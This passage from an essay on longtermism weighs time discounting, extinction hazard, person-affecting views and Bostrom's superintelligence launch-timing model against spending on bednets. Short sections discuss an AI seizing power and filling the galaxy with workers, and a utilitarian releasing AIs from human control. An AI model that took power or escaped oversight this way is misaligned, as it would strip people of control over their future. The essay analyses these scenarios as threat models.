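Kinship also seems irrelevant to a donor in London choosing between bednets and AI safety, because a child in Malawi today is as much a stranger to her as a child in 2500. Mogensen replies that some decisions, including those on risks from AI, belong to humanity as a whole, and that all future people are humanity's descendants. He imagines two mothers, each with a child who is drowning. A stranger is drowning too. The mothers must act together to save anyone, and they can save only two of the three. Together they have most reason to save their own two children, even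 though neither mother alone has a reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger.

Even if this works, the discount may be too small to matter. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) argue in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that discounts of this kind are too low to challenge longtermism, and Greaves and MacAskill's figures mostly support this. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, $100 spent on AI safety saves 100 future lives. At a weight of 1/500, these count as 0.2 lives, which is still eight times what $100 spent on bednets achieves. But if the returns to AI safety work have fallen tenfold since that estimate, bednets do slightly more good.

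Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency, and special obligations*, makes the stronger claim that nearness in time always strengthens some of our duties, whether or not the people we owe them to are kin. He imagines someone trapped in a bunker who can disarm only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 in seventy years. Many of the people Lloyd has asked think she should save the 5,000. That judgement implies discounting later deaths by at least 0.26% a year.

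Lloyd's view comes closest to meeting Parfit's demand for a reason that depends on time itself. Each person can affect only future events that a light signal from them could reach. The woman in the bunker and the people of the first town can affect almost all the same events, including many that will be over before anyone in the second town faces the missile. Lloyd suggests that sharing responsibility for these events creates a bond, as friendship does.

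The bond seems thin, and Lloyd admits that he can't yet define how much two people's responsibilities overlap. It also holds only between people who can have duties. If both towns had only infants in them, his argument would give no reason to save the earlier ones, though the intuition would presumably be just as strong.

Lloyd believes that a plausible version of his view would undermine longtermism. He uses an estimate that preventing engineered pandemics costs $7 per future life, compared with $3,500 to save a life with bednets. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that the duty to bring happy people into existence is as strong as the duty to save lives. Bednets are then the better use of money if the weight given to far-future people levels off a little below 1/500.

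To defeat the argument for AI safety, the weight given to later welfare would have to be below 1/4,000 on the restricted estimate, and below one in 40 trillion on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives. But Lloyd also says that nobody should save one person today rather than a billion people at any distance in time, so the weight he gives later welfare can't go below one in a billion. Whether his view defeats the argument therefore depends on how large the future is likely to be.

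Neither Mogensen nor Lloyd claims that a later death is less bad. In a 2003 survey by the psychologist Shane Frederick, 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year. Yet when he asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to match 100 lives saved now, the median answer was 324. As Lloyd observes, people can consistently think that two deaths are equally bad and that we have a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one. (They may also doubt that the later lives will really be saved.)

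*How to neglect the long term* (Wilkinson 2023) treats longtermism as a claim about which options are better, not about what we ought to do, and partiality is no objection to that claim. Greaves and MacAskill also defend a version about duty, but only for decisions where the stakes are very high, no serious moral constraints apply and people's personal prerogatives are comparatively minor. A government that puts AI risk first needs a claim about duty like this one, and may have to weigh it against what it owes its own citizens.

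### Extinction hazard as a discount

Someone who gives equal weight to all dates should still allow for the chance that later people will never exist. If humanity faces the same probability of extinction M every year, its chance of surviving for t years is (1 − M)ᵗ, and it can expect to last about 1/M years. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. If every such catastrophe were an extinction, and the risk stayed the same in every later century, M would be about 0.18% and humanity could expect to last about 550 more years.

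For the AI argument, a constant hazard has the same effect as a pure discount at the same rate. If the chance of AI catastrophe is 0.1%, the hazard cuts the far-future value of spending $100 on AI safety from 100 lives to about 0.05, roughly twice the value of spending it on bednets. If the chance is 10%, the value is about 5 lives, so AI safety could still take priority, but because of its benefits over the next few centuries rather than the next million years.

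Temporal neutrality also matters much less at this hazard rate. Adding a pure time discount rate of 0.1% a year removes nearly all the value of a million-year future, but it reduces the 550 years only to the equivalent of about 350.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that recognizing the risk of extinction can weaken the incentive to reduce it. In their model, each person has a yearly chance m of dying, and humanity has a yearly chance M of extinction. A selfish person discounts the future at roughly m + M. Someone who cares equally about their descendants discounts at M alone if the population is stable, because births offset ordinary deaths but nothing offsets extinction. When people come to believe that M is higher, they discount the future more, and Growiec and Prettner conclude that they will then be less willing to invest in it, including in preventing extinction.

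Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for projects that people expect to lower the hazard. The exception is large, since the whole aim of work on extinction risk is to lower the hazard. Their model includes no such project, so it can't show how much one would be worth.

The paradox holds for projects that reduce the hazard by a fixed amount, but not for those that reduce it by a fixed proportion. Suppose people raise their estimate of the yearly hazard from 0.1% to 0.2%, which halves the expected future from 1,000 years to 500. A project that cuts this year's hazard by 0.01 percentage points then adds 0.05 expected years instead of 0.1. A project that removes a tenth of this year's hazard adds 0.1 expected years under either estimate.

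Thorstad reached a related conclusion in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Let the chance of extinction be the same in every century, and count the full centuries that humanity can expect to survive:

| Chance of extinction per century | Expected centuries | Expected centuries with no risk in this one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 in 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 100 |

If every century is equally good and carries the same risk of extinction, removing all of this century's risk adds exactly one century's worth of value, however high the risk is. A higher risk means that removing it prevents more expected harm this century, but it also shortens the future we can expect afterwards. Anyone who argues that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important because the risk is high must therefore also assume that the risk will fall sharply once the present danger has passed. Philosophers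 call this assumption the time of perils hypothesis.

The hazard would have to fall steeply and soon. For humanity to expect a million years, as on the restricted estimate, the hazard must drop from one in six per century to about one in 10,000, some 1,700 times lower. At one in six, humanity has a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries and a 3% chance of surviving twenty, so a late fall would add little to the value of surviving this century.

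The best evidence that such a low hazard is possible is that our species has survived for about 300,000 years. Ord puts the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about one in 10,000 per century. But that is already as high as the total hazard can be if humanity is to expect a million-year future, so the risks people create would have to fall almost to zero.

Longtermists have suggested ways that risks might fall and stay low. Settlements on other planets could survive a nuclear war or a pandemic on Earth, though perhaps not an AI system able to follow them. Well-designed AI might guard against other dangers. If so, making AI safe would both prevent an AI disaster and reduce other risks, and the case for working on it would be stronger than the case for preventing a single disaster of another kind. Schmidt and Barrett add that institutions that work often persist,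 so good ones might keep risks low for a long time.

Recent history is evidence against the time of perils hypothesis, which says that the risk of extinction is high now but will later fall and stay low. Within a century, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI have all added to the natural risks, and nobody knows what risks later inventions will add. Safeguards would have to work against those too, for thousands of centuries. Schmidt and Barrett call the hypothesis controversial. They think it is easier to defend a concern for the next few thousand years, over which better institutions could improve people's lives as well as their chances of survival.

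A neutral longtermist doesn't have to be confident that the hazard will fall. If she gives a 99% chance to a constant risk of one in six per century, and a 1% chance to the risk falling to one in 10,000 after this century, removing all of this century's risk is worth about 18 centuries instead of one. Nearly all of that value comes from the 1% chance. The constant-hazard model therefore understates the value of prevention for anyone who is unsure of the model. But her case for putting AI first then depends mainly on an outcome she considers only 1% likely.

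## Views on which only particular people's interests count

Someone can give every date equal weight and still think that a future without people is no loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. If humanity dies out in 2100, that is bad for the people it kills. But people who would have been born later never exist, so their absence is bad for nobody, whether they would have been born in 2101 or 2400.

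Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate is 10¹⁴ future lives. On that estimate, this view removes nearly all the value of preventing extinction, because it counts only the eight billion people now alive, about one in 12,500 of the lives that the total view counts.

Most people who hold such a view also think it is bad to create someone whose life will be miserable, because it is bad for that person. So a tyranny that filled the galaxy with suffering would still be terrible on this view, and its later victims would matter as much as its earlier ones.

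### The non-identity problem

Parfit's best-known objection to person-affecting views starts from a choice between using up natural resources and conserving them. Using them up would make life slightly better in the near term, then much worse for many centuries. This seems to wrong the people of those later centuries, but the choice of policy also changes how people live, whom they meet and when they conceive children. A child conceived a month later would be a different child. Parfit asks how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

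After a few centuries, everyone alive under the wasteful policy exists because of it. If their lives are still worth living, the policy is not worse for any of them, and a person-affecting view seems to give no grounds for condemning it. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It applies fully to AI, which could change daily life more than railways did.

Parfit thought the wasteful policy was clearly worse, and proposed a principle to explain why. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would have lived instead. Wide person-affecting views allow such comparisons between different people, while narrow ones compare only how the same individual fares in each outcome. Narrow views therefore imply that the wasteful policy wrongs nobody in the later centuries.

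### A takeover that leaves the future full

Greaves and MacAskill argue that their case holds under different views of population ethics. AI supports that claim because an AI catastrophe need not leave the future empty. An AI system that seized power might settle other star systems, since extra resources help with almost any goal, and it would have a use for a huge workforce. A dictator's AI successor might do the same, perhaps with many human followers. If the future will be heavily populated with or without a takeover, safety work changes how well later lives go rather than how many there are, and on a wide person-affecting view, that can count as a gain.

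The gain could be large even if a takeover made little difference to each life. Suppose that 10¹⁴ individuals will live whether or not a takeover happens, and that a takeover would make each of their lives worse by 1% of the value of a good life. Preventing it is then worth 10¹² good lives. If $100 lowers the risk by 10⁻¹², as Greaves and MacAskill estimate, the expected benefit is one good life, or 40 times what the money would achieve if spent on bednets. This argument depends on temporal neutrality as heavily as the original. With a discount rate of 0.1% a year, the far-future benefit falls from one life to about 0.0009.

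The answer also depends on whether AIs can have welfare, since they might make up almost the entire workforce. Greaves and MacAskill say the leading theories in philosophy of mind allow for conscious software, and they find it plausible that conscious AIs would matter at least as much as humans. If they are wrong, a galaxy full of working machines has no more moral value than one without them, and there is again no loss on a person-affecting view.

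Comparing the two populations is harder still. They would consist of different individuals, so on a narrow view nobody in the takeover future is worse off, and only lives not worth living count against it. A wide view can compare the populations if they are the same size, but there is no reason to expect that. An AI maximising its workforce might create a million times as many minds as a human civilisation would. One could compare average welfare, or match individuals one to one and ignore the surplus. These methods can disagree, and the result of matching can depend on who is matched with whom.

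It is also not obvious that later lives would go worse after an AI takeover. An AI indifferent to its workers would have no reason to make them either happy or miserable, and humans who stayed in charge might treat their AIs badly. The reply is more convincing for a cruel dictatorship, because the ruler's aims give us grounds to expect worse lives.

### Neutrality about creating good lives

Katie Steele, a philosopher at the Australian National University, doubts that critics can avoid longtermism by being neutral about adding happy people. In *Neutrality about creating good lives* (2022), she first argues that neutrality has to mean that a world with the extra person and a world without her can't be ranked. Suppose we could add a person with a welfare of 4 or the same person with a welfare of 5. If each addition were exactly as good as adding nobody, the two additions would be equally good,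 but 5 is clearly better than 4.

This has odd consequences. Here are four outcomes with Steele's numbers, which come from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. The names are added.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3 | 4 | never exists |
| X | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Z | 3 | 3 | never exists |

X is W with Cal added, so neither is better. Y is better than X because it contains more welfare, shared more equally. W therefore can't be better than Y, or it would also be better than X. But Ben is worse off in Y than in W, and Ann is no better off, which means that adding Cal has offset Ben's loss.

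Adding Cal can also cancel a gain. Y is Z with Cal added, so Y is not better than Z. X is worse than Y, so X can't be better than Z either, even though Ben gains and Cal has a life worth living. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it cancels out benefits and harms to other people.

Steele uses the same point to criticise the philosopher Kieran Setiya, who had used neutrality to argue against longtermism. Setiya compared world peace, the death of 99% of humanity, and extinction. Many people think the step from peace to mass death is worse than the step from mass death to extinction, and Setiya thinks longtermists wrongly reverse this ranking by counting trillions of unborn people. Neutrality does prevent those trillions from making extinction far worse than mass death. But peace also brings many extra people into existence, so by the reasoning above,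 peace may not be better than extinction.

Preventing an AI catastrophe would likewise save eight billion people and allow later generations to be born. If the added generations cancel the benefit to those eight billion, neutrality undermines the ordinary case for AI safety as well as the longtermist one. Steele concludes that critics should instead question whether our everyday choices affect vast numbers of future people.

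A cruder view avoids the problem by counting only people who are alive now. Cal's interests then have no weight, so W and X are equally good, and both are better than Y and Z because Ben is better off. But the view also implies that Cal could be in agony without making any outcome worse, and that Parfit's wasteful policy is acceptable if its bad effects fall only on people not yet born. Still, it gives definite answers and can be applied directly to AI.

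### AI safety for people alive today

If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, the case for spending on AI safety doesn't depend on counting future people, because $100 spent on it saves an expected 0.8 lives among people alive today, compared with 0.025 for bednets. If the chance is 0.1%, the same $100 saves only 0.008 lives, about a third as many as bednets. The two are equal when the chance is about 0.3%.

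Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade (reported in Franzen 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power (cited in Alexander 2026, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*).

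These figures assume that the catastrophe kills everyone, but the survey question also covers outcomes that might not. If a takeover killed one person in ten, the 0.8 lives would become 0.08. The figures also assume that the catastrophe happens while today's people are still alive, which is true of Hubinger's decade but mostly false of a disaster in 2110. They ignore any fall in returns as spending on AI safety has grown. They also count lives rather than years of life, which makes AI safety look slightly better because bednets mostly save young children.

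This version of the argument hardly depends on temporal neutrality. If the catastrophe would come in 20 years, discounting at 3% a year reduces the 0.8 lives to about 0.44, which is still far more than bednets save.

### Bostrom's case for taking the risk

Living people might also gain a lot from advanced AI. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, might cure most diseases and stop ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and calculates how much risk people alive today should accept.

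He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about one in 1,400 a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If a person's yearly chance of dying is m and they discount later years at a rate ρ, their expected future is worth 1/(m + ρ) years. Write m₀ for the chance without superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ for the chance with it (1/1,400). Launching at once is then better than never launching if the risk that the launch kills everyone is below

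1 − (m₁ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ)

Bostrom gives the limit without discounting, and the other two follow from his formulas:

| Discount rate ρ | Value of future without superintelligence, in years | Value with it, if all goes well | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| 1.5% | 25 | 64 | 61% |
| 3% | 18 | 33 | 44% |

On these views, temporal neutrality favours haste. A person who cares equally about every year of her life would risk it for a 3% chance of living 1,400 years, whereas someone who discounts at 3% a year would want better than even odds. On the total view, neutrality has the opposite effect. Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* that a small gain in safety would justify millions of years of delay. On that view, the happiness of people who live after the delay makes up for the deaths of those who were waiting, but it can't if only people already alive count.

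This model mostly assumes prudential neutrality, since the years at stake are later years in existing people's lives. The longtermist argument for caution does not require that kind of neutrality, so a person could accept it even if she rejects Bostrom's 97% because she discounts her own old age.

The limit also depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk without discounting would be 33%. Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already has hundreds of them. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. But when he allows for this with a formula from health economics, the 97% limit falls only to about 93%.

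### When to launch

People can also wait for AI to become safer. In Bostrom's model, the best moment to launch comes when another year's safety progress is no longer worth another year of ordinary deaths. Suppose that the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. His formulas then give these waiting times:

| | No discounting | Discounting at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Life after launch is no better, only longer | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
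| Life after launch is ten times better | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |

If superintelligence only makes life longer, discounting favours a later launch, because most of the extra years are centuries away and count for little, while an early death takes away the years that count most. If it also makes life ten times better, discounting favours an earlier launch, because waiting postpones a benefit that would begin straight away, and an impatient person minds that delay more. With this rate of safety progress, discounting starts to favour an earlier launch once life after launch is about a quarter better than life now.

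The reversal applies only to the question of when to launch. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, a higher discount rate always lowers the acceptable risk, no matter how good life would be afterwards.

Bostrom also considers cases where the rate of safety progress changes over time. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have a system capable of superintelligence to test, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop it quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. Cheaper ways to extend life would justify a longer wait, because people would lose less from the delay.

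### Bostrom's limits and his critics

Bostrom's results cover only the interests of existing people. He leaves the impersonal perspective, which includes possible future generations, for later work, and sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. He also says that nobody controls the launch date, that a badly designed pause might drive research underground or into the military, and that the analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations". His limit of 97% applies to the chance that everyone dies. The acceptable chance of a misaligned superintelligence could be higher, since some people might survive one.

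In the model, life after a successful launch has a positive quality, and failure means death. It therefore leaves out futures in which people survive in permanent servitude and would rather be dead. Anyone who thinks such outcomes are likely should accept much less risk than the table allows.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's model ignores much of what living people want. Many of them care about future generations, and he suspects the average person would think you were mad if you offered them a life of 1,000 years in return for even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse. This objection works even if unborn people have no claims, because existing people are worse off by their own standards if the world they care about ends. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for relatives who are already alive, which he thinks roughly cancels out between young and old, but not their concern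 for future relatives.

Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A patient can agree to surgery, but whoever launches superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everyone else, and Haggstrom thinks they should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's people. Bostrom's calculation doesn't address this objection, because an average gain in life expectancy doesn't give anyone permission to impose the risk on others.

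Another worry is that policymakers will take the result literally. Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of leaving himself room to retreat to the modest claim that he was only exploring one perspective. That is a little unfair, since Bostrom states his perspective in the paper's abstract. But Bostrom also offers a practical slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", that people will remember more easily than the assumptions behind it.

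### Replacing humanity with happy AIs

Critics of the total view fear that people might risk human extinction for the sake of happy machines. In *Suicidal Compassion*, an essay published in AI Frontiers in September 2026, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that utilitarians at AI companies might do this. If AIs can be happier than humans and use fewer resources, giving them everything might maximise well-being. He cites a paper in which Carl Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to such AIs and the rest to humans.

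Some longtermist definitions allow for humans being replaced by other beings. Greaves and MacAskill count any descendants of at least comparable moral status as "human", even if they are not biological. Hendrycks reports that Bostrom's former institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", the risk to intelligent life from Earth, whether human or not, from "hx-risk", the risk to humans. If humans died out but happy AIs survived, only the hx-risk would have come about.

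Hendrycks has less evidence about what people at AI companies would do. He lists marriages and a shared house that link leading figures at Anthropic to the effective altruism movement, but these links don't show that any of them would accept extinction. He concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse it. He worries that they might have to choose between guaranteeing human survival and keeping open the chance of an immensely happy future. For example, most voters might decide to keep AIs under human control, and a utilitarian who thought this would sacrifice too much future happiness might release them anyway.

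A careful utilitarian has reasons not to replace humanity with AIs. Nobody has shown that AIs feel anything, and if they don't, replacing humanity with them would destroy everything a utilitarian values. Setting aside 0.01% of resources to keep humans alive would guard against this. Hendrycks answers that nobody can control the outcome that precisely. He prefers a theory he calls Eigenism, which weights concern for others by how closely connected we are to them. That would protect humanity from replacement, but it would probably also give less weight to people in the distant future, much as discounting for kinship does.

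His objection is to impartiality about who exists, which temporal neutrality doesn't imply. Someone who is neutral about time but holds a person-affecting view will think that killing everyone in 2100 is as bad as killing everyone today, and that the happiness of AI successors doesn't compensate for either. Discounting future well-being gives humans little protection. Suppose that AIs would produce ten times as much well-being each year as humanity, starting at once. A total utilitarian would then favour replacing humanity at any discount rate, because the AIs would produce more in every year. If the AIs produced nothing for the first 50 years, she would still favour replacement at any rate below about 4.6%.
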